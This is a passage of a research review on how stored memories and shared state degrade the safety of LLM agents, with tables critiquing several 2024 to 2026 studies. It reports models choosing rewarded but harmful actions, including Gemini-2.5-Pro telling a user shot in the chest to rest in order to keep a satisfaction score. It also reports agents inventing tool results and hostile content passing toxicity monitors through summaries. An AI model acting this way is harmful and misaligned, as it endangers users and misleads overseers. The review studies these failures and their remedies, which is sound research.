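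Shao and colleagues tested this with 40 hand-made cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For each case they wrote six past interactions, three successes and three failures, and added them to the prompt with success rates for each available action. The prompt defined success as a user satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100. The table shows how many of each model's answers Gemini-2.5-Pro judged unsafe in one run. Human judges disagreed with Gemini on at most two of the 40 answers from any model.

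| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

The paper states that leading models chose the historically rewarded but harmful action in more than 60 per cent of cases. That is true of the average in this run (68 per cent), but GPT-5's rate was 35 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Pro's was 98 per cent.

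In one medical case, a user wrote that they had been shot in the chest. In the stored figures, reassurance had a 99 per cent success rate and advice to go to an emergency room had a 1 per cent rate, because past users had complained about false alarms. Gemini-2.5-Pro told the user to rest and breathe steadily, citing the need for a high satisfaction score. When a user with the same injury asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether to go to hospital, it told them to call emergency services, reasoning that the low ratings came from cases that were not emergencies.

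No model gave an unsafe answer when the prompt had a line saying there was no memory yet instead of the records. The rest of the prompt, including the target score, stayed the same, so this control isolates the effect of the records much better than the SE-Agent comparison does. It doesn't show whether the same records would mislead a model that had no target score. The hand-made records were also extreme, so the results don't show how often ordinary use would produce a store like this.

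Shao and colleagues suggest that models resist bad records more in medicine and finance because the stakes are higher. Finance fits this explanation, with 22 unsafe answers out of 70 across all models, but medicine had 50, not far below the 56 in sales. Some finance questions may have been easier to reject. In one, the user wanted to steal from a grandmother's retirement account, which is clearly wrong whatever the records contain.

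Records of past success may also make agents less likely to report failure. In another test, Shao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks that needed a tool and made the tool fail. With about 1,300 stored plans in memory, Qwen3-Coder invented a result in 22 tasks and GPT-4.1 in 21, compared with 19 and 18 without memory. Each difference is only three tasks and could easily be due to chance.

### A sudden change after 60 conversations

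The researchers also let a memory store grow through 100 simulated customer-service conversations. Qwen2.5-72B played both the customer and the service agent, and another agent rated each reply. Every ten rounds, they tested the service agent on ten queries. The share of unsafe answers was stable until round 60, when it rose abruptly. According to the logs, the agent had issued a refund for an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating.

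A single rating could have this effect because the prompt listed the past success rate of each action. Suppose the agent has explained a policy 50 times and received a high rating 40 times, a success rate of 80 per cent. If its first refund then gets a high rating, refunds have a success rate of 100 per cent. An agent that always picks the action with the highest rate will switch to refunds at once.

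An agent that copies past records at random would change more gradually. Let $s$ be the share of refunds in its store. Suppose a refund earns a high enough rating for storage with probability $a$, and any other action with probability $b$. If each batch of stored records replaces the last, the expected share $s'$ in a large new batch satisfies

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

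With invented values of $a = 0.95$, $b = 0.5$ and an initial refund share of 5 per cent, refunds make up about 57 per cent of the store after five batches and 97 per cent after ten. The share approaches 100 per cent whenever $a$ is greater than $b$. Cheng and colleagues describe a similar extreme, in which a store eventually contains almost only untrustworthy shortcuts, but they don't prove that it happens. The share would settle at a lower level if the model sometimes ignored its records and followed the refund policy.

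The explanation based on the logs is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not rerun the conversations without the refund record. The test set is also small, with each query accounting for ten percentage points. The rating prompt in the paper's appendix is for a sales agent selling a drone, and the agent gets a high score only if it lies about the product, so it is unclear how the rater treated refunds or how closely its ratings resembled those of real customers.

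### Results with GPT-5.2

The study by Cheng and colleagues appears to be the closest to a repeat on a newer model. They tested GPT-5.2 and the smaller Qwen3-32B with three existing memory methods, DC, Memento and ReasoningBank. Each agent began with an empty store and worked through harmless tasks in science, mathematics, tool use or programming, and was told after each one only whether its answer was correct. The researchers then froze the store and measured how often the agent met standards of safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness, where these applied. The table shows the change in this combined trust score, in percentage points, from each method's score with an empty store.

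| Model and tasks | DC | Memento | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, science | +6.2 | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, mathematics | −5.6 | −4.0 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, tool use | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, programming | −0.7 | −0.6 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5.2, science | +6.8 | +4.2 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, mathematics | −1.6 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.2, tool use | −6.0 | +3.3 | −17.7 |
| GPT-5.2, programming | +1.3 | +1.3 | −0.2 |

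The score fell in 18 of the 24 cases, including all six in mathematics, but many of the changes were small. The largest was a fall from 75.8 to 58.1 per cent, for GPT-5.2 on tool use with ReasoningBank.

The starting scores also help separate the effect of the prompt from that of the memories. On the science test, GPT-5.2 scored 60.7 per cent by itself and 81.3 per cent with ReasoningBank's set-up and an empty store. Adding the memories lowered the score by only 1.5 points. In 13 of the 24 cases, the set-up changed the score more than the memories did, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. This strengthens the doubt about the SE-Agent result, which came from comparing a bare prompt with a full memory.

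The combined score does not show whether refusals fell. An agent could become less fair and more truthful and finish with the same score. The evidence for a large loss of refusals therefore comes mainly from the two Qwen models that Shao and colleagues tested, and it is not yet known whether leading 2026 models would lose refusals in the same way.

### How well the remedies worked

Shao and colleagues tried adding a caution that the memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide for itself. It restored only 12.5 of the 45 percentage points that SE-Agent's refusal rate had lost, and removed 7.5 of the 20 points that the attack success rate had gained. In the hand-made cases, it reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. The caution did not change the agent's 60 per cent success rate on 50 software problems.

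Cheng and colleagues tested two additions to ReasoningBank. The first had the model reflect on safety when it wrote a memory. With GPT-5.2, this reduced the loss of trust on tool use from 17.7 to 9.3 points but increased the loss on science from 1.5 to 7.0. The second, an external guard on the agent's output, raised Qwen3-32B's final trust score on programming from 39.5 to 76.9 per cent, but on one set of science questions its accuracy was 75.0 per cent with the guard and 87.5 per cent without it.

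Their method, also called TAME, stores each lesson with an estimate of its past usefulness and a note about possible risks. The estimate determines which lessons the agent retrieves, and the agent reads the note along with the lesson. The trust score still fell in six of eight combinations of model and task type, but by no more than 3.4 points. The notes may have contributed little, since the final trust score in a test on science tasks was 80.7 per cent both with and without them.

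## Spread from one agent to others through shared state

Most of the effects described so far involve an agent reading what it wrote earlier. When agents share text, an entry can also change the behaviour of agents that did not write it. These agents often have less information for judging the entry than its author did, because the text may not show who wrote it or what evidence it came from.

### Routes between agents

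An agent may read the raw transcript of a conversation, or a summary that a model updates as the conversation continues. It may search a shared database or open a shared file. It may also use a tool that another agent set up. Agent programs list their tools in a *tool registry*, which links each tool's name to its code and settings.

| Route | What reaches the next agent | What it can usually see of the author and source |
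|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | Earlier messages, word for word | The sender of each message and any evidence the sender quoted |
| Running summary | A model's shortened account | Often neither, unless the summary names them |
| Shared database | Entries that match a search | Whatever the system stores with the entry, such as a file and line number |
| Shared file | Lines that any agent may have edited | Only what the line itself contains, unless the agent checks the edit history |
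| Tool registry | The result of calling a tool | The tool's name and description |

If agent B read the full transcript of A's work, it would see that A was correcting documentation when it skipped the slow test. A summary might record only that the team skips this test.

Errors that spread through a tool registry can be even harder to see. In an example from *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026), one agent sets up a data-cleaning tool that writes dates with the year first. A second agent calls the tool by name, expecting the month first, and its analysis goes wrong. A standard log would show only a successful tool call.

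Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, only 153 deal with provenance, the record of who or what wrote an entry and from which source, and only 72 deal with authority, which is what permits an entry to influence an action. In one experiment they cite, an agent did worse with a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but dropped its source than with an empty memory, because it could no longer correct the conclusion. Storing the source first fixed the problem.

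### A hostile reply in a simulated forum

*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hostility spreads from one agent to others in a simulated Reddit-style forum. In each discussion, one agent replied to a human-written post, and other agents continued the thread.

The researchers ran every discussion twice, instructing the first agent to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other. They kept the starting post, the order of replies, the other agents and the random settings the same. They instructed the other agents to act as engaged users, with nothing to encourage hostility, so a consistent difference in their messages must come from the first agent's behaviour.

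The main test used 200 pairs of runs with GPT-4o-mini. Each later agent read the message it was answering and a running summary of the discussion. A program called Detoxify scored every message and summary for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for overtly toxic text.

Every summary scored below 0.5 for toxicity, with an average of 0.085 in the hostile runs and 0.0007 in the neutral ones. Yet the later agents' messages averaged 0.141 after a hostile first reply and 0.001 after a neutral one. A minority of very hostile replies probably accounts for much of the 0.141 average, since the most toxic 5 per cent of messages in the hostile runs scored about 0.93 or higher.

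Wang and colleagues call it *memory laundering* when a summary leaves out the insults but keeps the sense of conflict. In one of their examples, the summary reports a heated discussion with strong disagreement. Such a summary can be entirely accurate, unlike the distorted memories in the section on drift. A model that reads it may simply write a reply that suits a heated discussion.

The paper also says that at least 99 per cent of summaries would pass a threshold as low as 0.03. That can't be true of the hostile runs in the main test, where the average score was 0.085. If 99 per cent of those summaries had scored below 0.03 and the rest below 0.5, the average would have been at most 0.035. A stricter monitor might therefore have caught more of them than the paper suggests.

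### The sub-threshold propagation gap

A monitor that blocks only text above a threshold would have let all these summaries through. Wang and colleagues measure the influence that remains behind such a monitor with the *sub-threshold propagation gap*, or SPG. Let $M_t$ be the summary at step $t$, $v_{t+1}$ the next message, and $\tau$ the threshold. Then

$$\mathrm{SPG}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{tox}(v_{t+1}) \mid \mathrm{tox}(M_t) < \tau,\ \text{hostile}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{tox}(v_{t+1}) \mid \mathrm{tox}(M_t) < \tau,\ \text{neutral}\big]$$

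Each term is an average toxicity score for messages that follow a summary below the threshold. The first term covers the runs with a hostile first agent, and the second covers the neutral runs. In the main test, the gap was 0.141 − 0.001 = 0.140.

Because no summary reached 0.5, the condition excluded nothing and the two sets of runs stayed matched. A lower threshold could exclude many summaries from the hostile runs but few from the neutral ones, so the measure would compare the mildest hostile discussions with nearly all the neutral ones.

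A positive gap doesn't prove that the summary caused the difference, because the agents also read the message they were answering. The researchers varied what later agents could read to separate the effect of the summary from that of the message. The *average shift* in the table is the difference between hostile and neutral runs across all messages that the first agent did not write.

| What later agents read | Average shift | SPG | Toxicity of the final message |
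|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.268 | Not applicable | 0.143 |
| Previous message only | 0.166 | Not applicable | 0.017 |
| Summary only | 0.012 | 0.097 | 0.033 |
| Previous message and summary | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.147 |

The full transcript had the largest effect on average, as one would expect when the hostile message stays in view for the whole discussion.

Including a summary alongside the previous message hardly changed the average shift, but it made the final message much more hostile. With only the previous message, the hostility had almost disappeared by the final message, which scored 0.017. With the summary, the final message scored 0.147. The summary appears to have kept the conflict going after the original insult was no longer visible.

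Wang and colleagues emphasise a different result, the gap of 0.097 when agents read only the summary. This gap is harder to interpret because the average shift in the same condition was 0.012. Both figures compare hostile runs with neutral ones, and all the summaries were below the threshold, so the two measures must select or weight the messages differently.

The effect also appeared in a tree-shaped discussion, where the gap was 0.049 and the average shift 0.039. Spreading replies over several branches seems to weaken the hostility, while repeated hostile messages from the first agent strengthened it.

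### Cleaning before and after the summary

The researchers then removed toxic text either from each message before storing and summarising it or from the finished summary, and compared the results. Both methods used the 0.5 threshold.

| Cleaning method | Average shift | SPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| Rewrite the finished summary | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Block unsafe summary updates | 0.041 | 0.103 |
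| Redact toxic messages before storage | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| Rewrite toxic messages before storage | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

Cleaning the messages before summarising them reduced the gap to about 0.0005, while cleaning the finished summary left a gap of at least 0.086. The order can matter because only text that scores above 0.5 triggers cleaning. A message full of insults scores above that threshold, but a model's summary of it as "a heated exchange" scores below it.

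However, the comparison changes more than the order. Cleaning messages before storage keeps hostile text out of both the summary and the transcript that later agents read directly. A closer test would clean only the copy that goes into the summary and leave the previous message unchanged.

The results for the finished summary are also puzzling. Every summary in the main test was below 0.5, so a cleaner with that threshold should have had little or nothing to rewrite. Yet the average shift fell from 0.168 to 0.024, even though the previous message alone had produced a shift of 0.166. These conditions may have differed in more than timing.

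Results from a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, give less support for the rule. Its gap before any cleaning was only 0.015 (standard error 0.008), although its average shift was 0.130. Cleaning only the memory left a gap of 0.003, and cleaning only the transcript left 0.005. These differences are too small and uncertain to show which order is better.

With Llama, the researchers also tried the more common approach of filtering what agents write. Filtering reduced the toxicity of the final message from 0.121 to 0.020 but left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.014. Cleaning both the transcript and the memory reduced the average shift to 0.011 and the gap to 0.001.

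The evidence for cleaning before summarising therefore comes mainly from GPT-4o-mini. Both models date from 2024. All the toxicity scores come from one program, with no human ratings to check them. The forum had no tools or long histories. Wang and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in deployed systems.

### A preference for long answers

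Stored examples might also pass on an unstated preference. In *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026), a source agent wrote four candidate answers to each question, and an evaluator chose one to store. A normal evaluator judged quality, while a biased one also favoured longer answers. A second agent, whose own evaluator had no preference for length, then used the stored answers to help it answer new questions.

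Liu compared how the second agent behaved with a biased store and with a clean one. The measure, $\Gamma$, is the Wasserstein distance between two sets of scores. For sets of equal size, this is the average gap between scores of the same rank. Liu also tested a bias towards signs of authority, such as the phrase "studies show".

| Model or test | Bias | Number of runs | $\Gamma$ with unmerged answers |
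|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Chat | Length | 3 | 13.18 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Length | 3 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Length | 1 | 0.00 |
| Controlled authority tests | Authority | 15 | 0.00 |

The length preference passed to the second agent on only one model. When a model merged and summarised the stored answers, $\Gamma$ on DeepSeek V4-Chat fell to 2.03, presumably because summaries are shorter than the originals. The paper's abstract also reports 11.45 for authority bias, but that figure comes from one exploratory run, and the 15 controlled runs did not reproduce it.

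Even the positive result, 13.18, is hard to interpret. Liu defines evaluator scores as lying between 0 and 1, so the distance between two sets of scores can't exceed 1. If 13.18 is instead a difference in word count, it is larger than the 8-word difference in the bias check, where answers from the biased evaluator averaged 298 words and the others 290. Elsewhere, the study reports 6.82 and 9.7 for fully biased stores.

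The zeros for newer models may reflect the temperature setting rather than resistance to the bias. Liu set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Four answers to the same question should then be nearly identical, leaving the biased evaluator little to choose between. If both evaluators chose the same answers, the two stores would be identical and $\Gamma$ would be zero for any model. Liu suggests that upgrading to a newer model may be the simplest remedy, but one would first have to show that the two stores given to the newer models differed.

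Liu also reports "no observed safe threshold" for the share of biased entries. On DeepSeek-Chat, $\Gamma$ rose from 1.2 when 20 per cent of the stored answers were biased to 9.7 when all of them were. But 20 per cent was the lowest share tested, so the result doesn't cover stores with 1 or 5 per cent biased entries. It also doesn't apply to DeepSeek V4-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, where Liu found no effect even with fully biased stores. Chance differences between two sets of answers can also produce a small positive Wasserstein distance, because the distance can't be negative.

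### Errors in a pipeline of agents

Agents often work in a pipeline, each taking over from the one before. For *Persistent Semantic Entities*, Wang built a pipeline of a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. All four used GPT-4o-mini, each with its own instructions and context. Wang gave unwanted content only to the planner. Across the wider study, such content included false facts, preferences, instructions and changes of style.

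A judge model then checked each agent's output for the unwanted content. Without any checks between agents, the results from 100 runs were:

| Agent | Contaminated runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Planner | 40 |
| Executor | 47 |
| Specialist | 72 |
| Validator | 75 |

Wang describes this increase from 40 to 75 as a 1.9-fold amplification. In 39 runs, all four agents produced contaminated output, so almost every case visible at the first stage persisted to the last. In at least 35 other runs, the validator's output was contaminated although the planner's was not.

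The unwanted content could have remained hidden in those runs until it became relevant. Suppose the planner learns that it should always recommend Python. Its plan may call for a program without naming a language, so the preference appears only when a later agent chooses one. Someone who checked only the planner's output would see nothing wrong. Wang found a similar delay within single conversations. In three of twelve combinations of model and type of content, the unwanted behaviour was absent at first but present in every run by turn 20.

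How long planted content lasted depended on its type. A planted preference was still present after 20 turns in all three models tested. False facts lasted in two Qwen models, but GPT-4o-mini never adopted them. A false fact can contradict what a model learned in training, but a preference such as always recommending Python does not.

Checking every handover between agents reduced contamination in the validator's output from 75 per cent to zero. It didn't prevent the initial error, because at least one agent still produced contaminated output in 60 of 100 runs. The checks compared outputs with clean references that Wang had generated before adding the unwanted content, which most working systems don't have.

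### When later agents correct errors

A chain of agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. Each later agent read the question and all earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split the answers into claims and scored how poorly reference facts and a model judge supported each one.

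In 250 chains of three agents, the average error score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In chains of two, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Later agents corrected or weakened 54.6 per cent of the tracked claims and worsened 7.3 per cent of them. They deleted or overcorrected another 15.2 per cent, which may help explain why factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while the error score improved.

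The design doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reading earlier answers. The reported averages for each model exactly match those for each position, as they would if GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. The average for both Llama and the third position, for example, is 0.272413. The change of model at each step could therefore explain part of the improvement. Running the same models in different orders, and also having each model answer alone, would separate the two effects.

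These results are compatible with those from Wang's pipeline because the setups differed. Jamshidi and colleagues used errors about widely documented subjects, which a later model can often correct from its own knowledge, and their agents all answered the same question. In Wang's pipeline, each agent had a different role, and at least some of the planted content was a preference with no fact to check it against.

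The note about the slow test is more like the preference, since B's training gives it nothing to check the note against.

### Shared stores compared with separate ones

None of these experiments compares shared and separate stores using the same agents and the same error. The forum study comes close by varying what agents can read, but all of its summaries and transcripts are shared. Wang also tested planted content with and without the mechanism that carries state across agents and sessions. With it, contamination fell from 95 to 70 per cent in Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and rose from 45 to 50 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. These figures measure how often the content affected a run, not how many agents it reached.

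A simple calculation shows what a direct comparison would need to measure. Suppose ten agents each retrieve a certain wrong entry twice if it is in their store. At each retrieval, there is a chance $c$ that the agent notices the error and deletes the entry. Otherwise it acts on it. After $k$ possible retrievals, the expected number of wrong actions is

$$W(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (1-c)^i$$

With $c = 0.1$, a wrong entry in one agent's separate store leads to $W(2) = 1.7$ wrong actions on average. If all ten agents share the store, the average rises to $W(20) = 7.9$ because sharing exposes nine more agents to the error. The increase is less than tenfold because one agent's correction protects the others.

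The result reverses if the error is so common that every agent would write it independently. Ten separate stores would then lead to about 17 wrong actions in total, because each agent has to find and delete its own copy. One shared entry would still lead to 7.9. A shared store therefore spreads rare errors more widely but can reduce the number of wrong actions that common errors cause before they are deleted.

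The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the records of wrong actions, which could enter the store and cause more errors. It also assumes that $c$ is the same in both cases. In practice, the agent that wrote an entry may have other records of how it arose, while another agent has only the text. Including the source, the author and when the entry applies would help other agents notice mistakes.

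Sharing also spreads useful experience. In the banking experiment, for example, each model benefited from the other's store. A fair test of shared stores would count these gains as well as the spread of errors. It would also separate accidental errors from planted ones, since an attacker can design an entry that agents will pass on (discussed in the section on deliberate poisoning).

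## Conventions and shared errors across large groups of agents

The experiments in the previous section followed a known error or preference from one agent to the next. Larger groups of agents can also settle on a habit that nobody gave them, even when each agent remembers only its own recent interactions. When agents publish text that others can search, a similar process can narrow the range of text the whole group reads.

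### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies groups of agents playing a naming game. In the main version, 24 agents run on the same model. At each step, the program picks two of them at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

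Each agent's prompt contains the rules and a record of its last five interactions, with both players' letters and the points. The record starts empty. The prompt describes a game with one partner and doesn't mention a group, so no agent has a reason to aim for group-wide agreement. The program also shuffles the list of letters every time so that a habit of picking the first one can't determine the result.

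Each group settled on a single letter. Groups running on Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed by about round 15, where a round is a unit of time adjusted for group size. Groups running on Llama-2-70b took longer. In further tests with Llama-3-70B, groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

At first, several letters were about equally common and most pairs failed to match. Then one letter quickly took over. A simpler version with two letters, Q and M, shows how agents use their memory. Llama-3.1 agents repeated their letter 99.4 per cent of the time after one successful interaction and switched to their partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time after one failure.

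This rule alone would never produce agreement, because two agents that chose different letters would swap them and leave the totals unchanged. Agreement must therefore come from the exceptions and from the older rounds in memory. If chance gives one letter a lead, more agents remember that letter succeeding recently, so they keep choosing it. Once it fills every agent's memory, the agents usually have little reason to change.

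### A group bias that single agents lack

If two letters are equally good, each should win about half the time. Ashery and colleagues tested this in 40 runs per model and compared the results with the choices of agents that had no memory yet.

| Model | Agents with no memory that chose M (%) | Groups that settled on M, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48.7 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.8 | 40 |
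| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2 | 26 |
| Llama-2-70b | 50.1 | 36 |

None of the first choices differed significantly from an even split. Llama-3 agents chose M slightly less often than Q at first, yet they settled on M every time. The evidence of a group bias for Claude is weak, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

The bias comes from how agents respond to their history. The next table shows Llama-3.1's choices after two interactions. Each row compares a history with the same history after swapping Q and M.

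| First two interactions | Chance of choosing M next (%) | Chance of choosing Q after the mirror-image history (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose M, then Q, and failed both times | 84.8 | 45.1 |
| Failed with Q, then succeeded with M | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Succeeded with Q, then failed with Q | 93.6 | 84.1 |
| Succeeded twice with M | 99.9 | 98.9 |

An agent that treated the letters alike would have equal figures in each row. If all eight histories are equally common, agents choose M 56.3 per cent of the time in their third interaction, and nearly four fifths of the excess over 50 per cent comes from agents that have failed twice. Later interactions increase M's lead because agents then meet partners who already favour M.

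A developer who tested one agent with an empty memory would miss this bias but could find others. For example, when agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, single agents strongly preferred A, and the groups also settled on A.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

The researchers then filled every agent's memory with one letter and had a *committed minority* of agents always choose the other. They looked for the smallest minority that could convert the rest of the group.

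| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70b | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The required share ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, the upper end of which is no longer a minority. M was harder to overturn in every group with a clear bias towards it. Llama-3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. With Claude, the two letters were equally hard to overturn, which fits its weaker group bias. The Llama-3 figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because those agents remembered only three interactions and the researchers ran each test three times instead of ten.

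A small minority can succeed because each convert then helps to persuade others. Suppose an uncommitted agent chooses whichever letter most of its last five partners chose. Let $m$ be the share of committed agents and $q$ the share of all agents now choosing the new letter. In a large group, the next share is

$$q' = m + (1-m)\big[10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5\big]$$

The square brackets contain the chance that at least three of five random partners chose the new letter. The new letter spreads to only about 11 per cent of agents when $m = 0.10$, but eventually reaches everyone when $m = 0.20$. The tipping point is about 16.5 per cent, or four agents out of 24. This invented rule treats both letters alike, so it can't reproduce the large differences in the table.

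Unlike the letters, some real working habits are also better than others, and agents don't usually earn points just for matching. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and all agents in a group used the same model. The experiment shows that separate, short memories are enough for a group-wide habit to form, but not how often this happens among working agents.

### Transmission chains

In a *transmission chain*, each agent receives the previous agent's text, produces a new version and passes it on. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) ran chains of 50 steps from 20 human-written texts. It used six models, which are now old, and repeated each chain five times. All the agents in a chain had the same instruction, which was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it.

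After every step, the researchers automatically measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty, and length in characters. Toxicity was a classifier's estimate of whether the text was rude or disrespectful. Positivity was a sentiment score. Difficulty was an estimate of the years of education a reader would need, based on sentence length and hard words.

Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Positivity changed little when agents rephrased texts, but it changed more under the two looser instructions. On average, texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B.

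To measure these tendencies, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain, $p_{50}$, from its value in the original text, $p_0$:

$$p_{50} = a + s\,p_0$$

If $s$ is between 0 and 1, repeating the chain brings the value closer to a fixed point, which they call an *attractor*:

$$p^* = \frac{a}{1-s}$$

An attractor's strength is defined as $1-s$, where $s$ is the slope of the fitted line. Suppose the line for length is $600 + 0.4p_0$, where $p_0$ is the text's length in characters at the start of a chain. The attractor is then 1,000 characters, the length that the line leaves unchanged, and its strength is 0.6. A text of 2,000 characters would be 1,400 long after one chain and 1,160 after a second.

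The fitted lines had an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. Among the properties, toxicity had the strongest attractors. Among the instructions, continuing a text produced the strongest attractors, followed by taking inspiration from it and then rephrasing it. Extra tests that changed only how much freedom the instruction allowed confirmed this pattern.

Strength in this sense measures how much the final value depends on the starting text, not how close together the chains end up. With both Llama-3 models, the chains' final positivity values formed two clusters, which a single fixed point can't describe.

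The results of one rewrite could also mislead someone choosing a model for a long chain. When told to take inspiration, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic.

The fall in toxicity is consistent with the forum experiment in the previous section, where hostility almost disappeared by the end when agents read only the previous message. The chain study didn't measure factual accuracy, so it remains possible that a note could become polite and easy to read while no longer stating the conditions under which it was correct.

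### Writing into a searchable collection

Agents can influence each other without direct contact. One agent publishes a page, a search engine indexes it, and another agent retrieves the page and writes a new one based on it. This is the feedback loop from the section on self-stored errors, with the web or a company's document database in place of one agent's memory.

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated the loop for ten rounds. They began with a collection of human-written documents and 200 questions from each of four factual question sets. Five models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA2-13B, first answered from their own knowledge. The researchers added these answers to the collection, and in each later round the models searched it, answered again and added the new answers.

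Model-written text immediately rose to the top of the search results. After the first addition of five answers per question, it filled 81 to 86 per cent of the top five places with BGE-base, a search model that compares meanings, and 20 to 58 per cent with BM25, an older method that matches keywords. By the tenth round, human-written text made up less than 10 per cent of the top 50 results on all four sets.

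Part of that decline comes from the number of model-written answers. If five models each add one answer to every question per round, the collection has 50 model-written answers per question after ten rounds, enough to fill the top 50. Those answers also address the exact question, so a search engine could rank them highly even if it doesn't favor machine-written text.

At first, the added text often made searches more accurate. With BM25 on one dataset, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results rose from 62.5 to 82.0 per cent. Over the later rounds, this measure fell by an average of 21.4 per cent on one dataset and 19.4 per cent on another. Yet the models' answers stayed about as accurate, while the top results became more alike.

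Search accuracy could fall without affecting the answers because the models' earlier answers had crowded other documents out of the top results. By round ten, the top results almost always contained the correct answer when a model answered correctly and almost never did when it answered wrongly, even though a human document that could have corrected the error might still be further down the list. Answers to fewer than 1 per cent of questions changed from right to wrong or back between rounds, so the loop preserved the errors the models already made.

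### Newer simulations

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested a more recent model on 1,000 questions. They collected ten web pages for each question and had GPT-5-nano combine random selections of them into 20 new articles, written to rank well in searches. They added one article per question in each round. The table shows the share of AI-written pages in the top ten results and the accuracy of the final answers when BM25 or a language model ranks the pages.

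| AI-written share of the collection (%) | BM25: AI-written share of results (%) | BM25: accuracy (%) | Model ranker: AI-written share of results (%) | Model ranker: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68.2 | 0 | 68.4 |
| 33 | 42.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 | 70.2 |
| 50 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 76.0 | 70.9 |
| 67 | 81.0 | 67.7 | 80.0 | 70.2 |

Accuracy again barely changed, even though the sources did. The AI-written articles were also correct more often than the original pages (66.8 versus 51.7 per cent), so ranking them higher was partly justified. Yu and colleagues call this a collapse in diversity, but they measured only how many results were AI-written, not how similar the results were to one another. Their experiment also isn't a closed loop, because the model wrote every article from the original pages and never from earlier AI-written ones.

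Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, tested newer models on sources that came to include the models' own output, and measured diversity directly. In each round, a model answered the same question ten times using a set of reference pages, then expanded one of its answers into an online article. In one design, each round's article replaced one of the original references. In a more realistic design, it joined a growing pool from which a search tool selected the ten most relevant passages.

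For questions asking for a list, such as the best video games, the study counted the answers as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same items. For other open questions, the two answers in every sampled pair had to be paraphrases of each other. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6 per cent ended in collapse. The table gives some of the results.

| Design | Model | Questions | Collapsed at start (%) | Collapsed at end (%) |
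|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one reference per round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 list | 3.0 | 88.1 |
| Replace one reference per round | Gemini 3 Pro | 60 list | 3.3 | 80.0 |
| Replace one reference per round | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 list | 1.7 | 91.7 |
| Search a growing pool | GPT-5.2 | 742 list | 7.0 | 73.9 |
| Search a growing pool | GPT-5.2 | 102 other | 7.8 | 83.3 |

Answers did not collapse in a control without self-written articles, but a single such article was enough to start a collapse. With GPT-5.2 Chat, 22.8 per cent of list questions had collapsed after the researchers replaced one reference, and 28.7 per cent after they replaced all of them.

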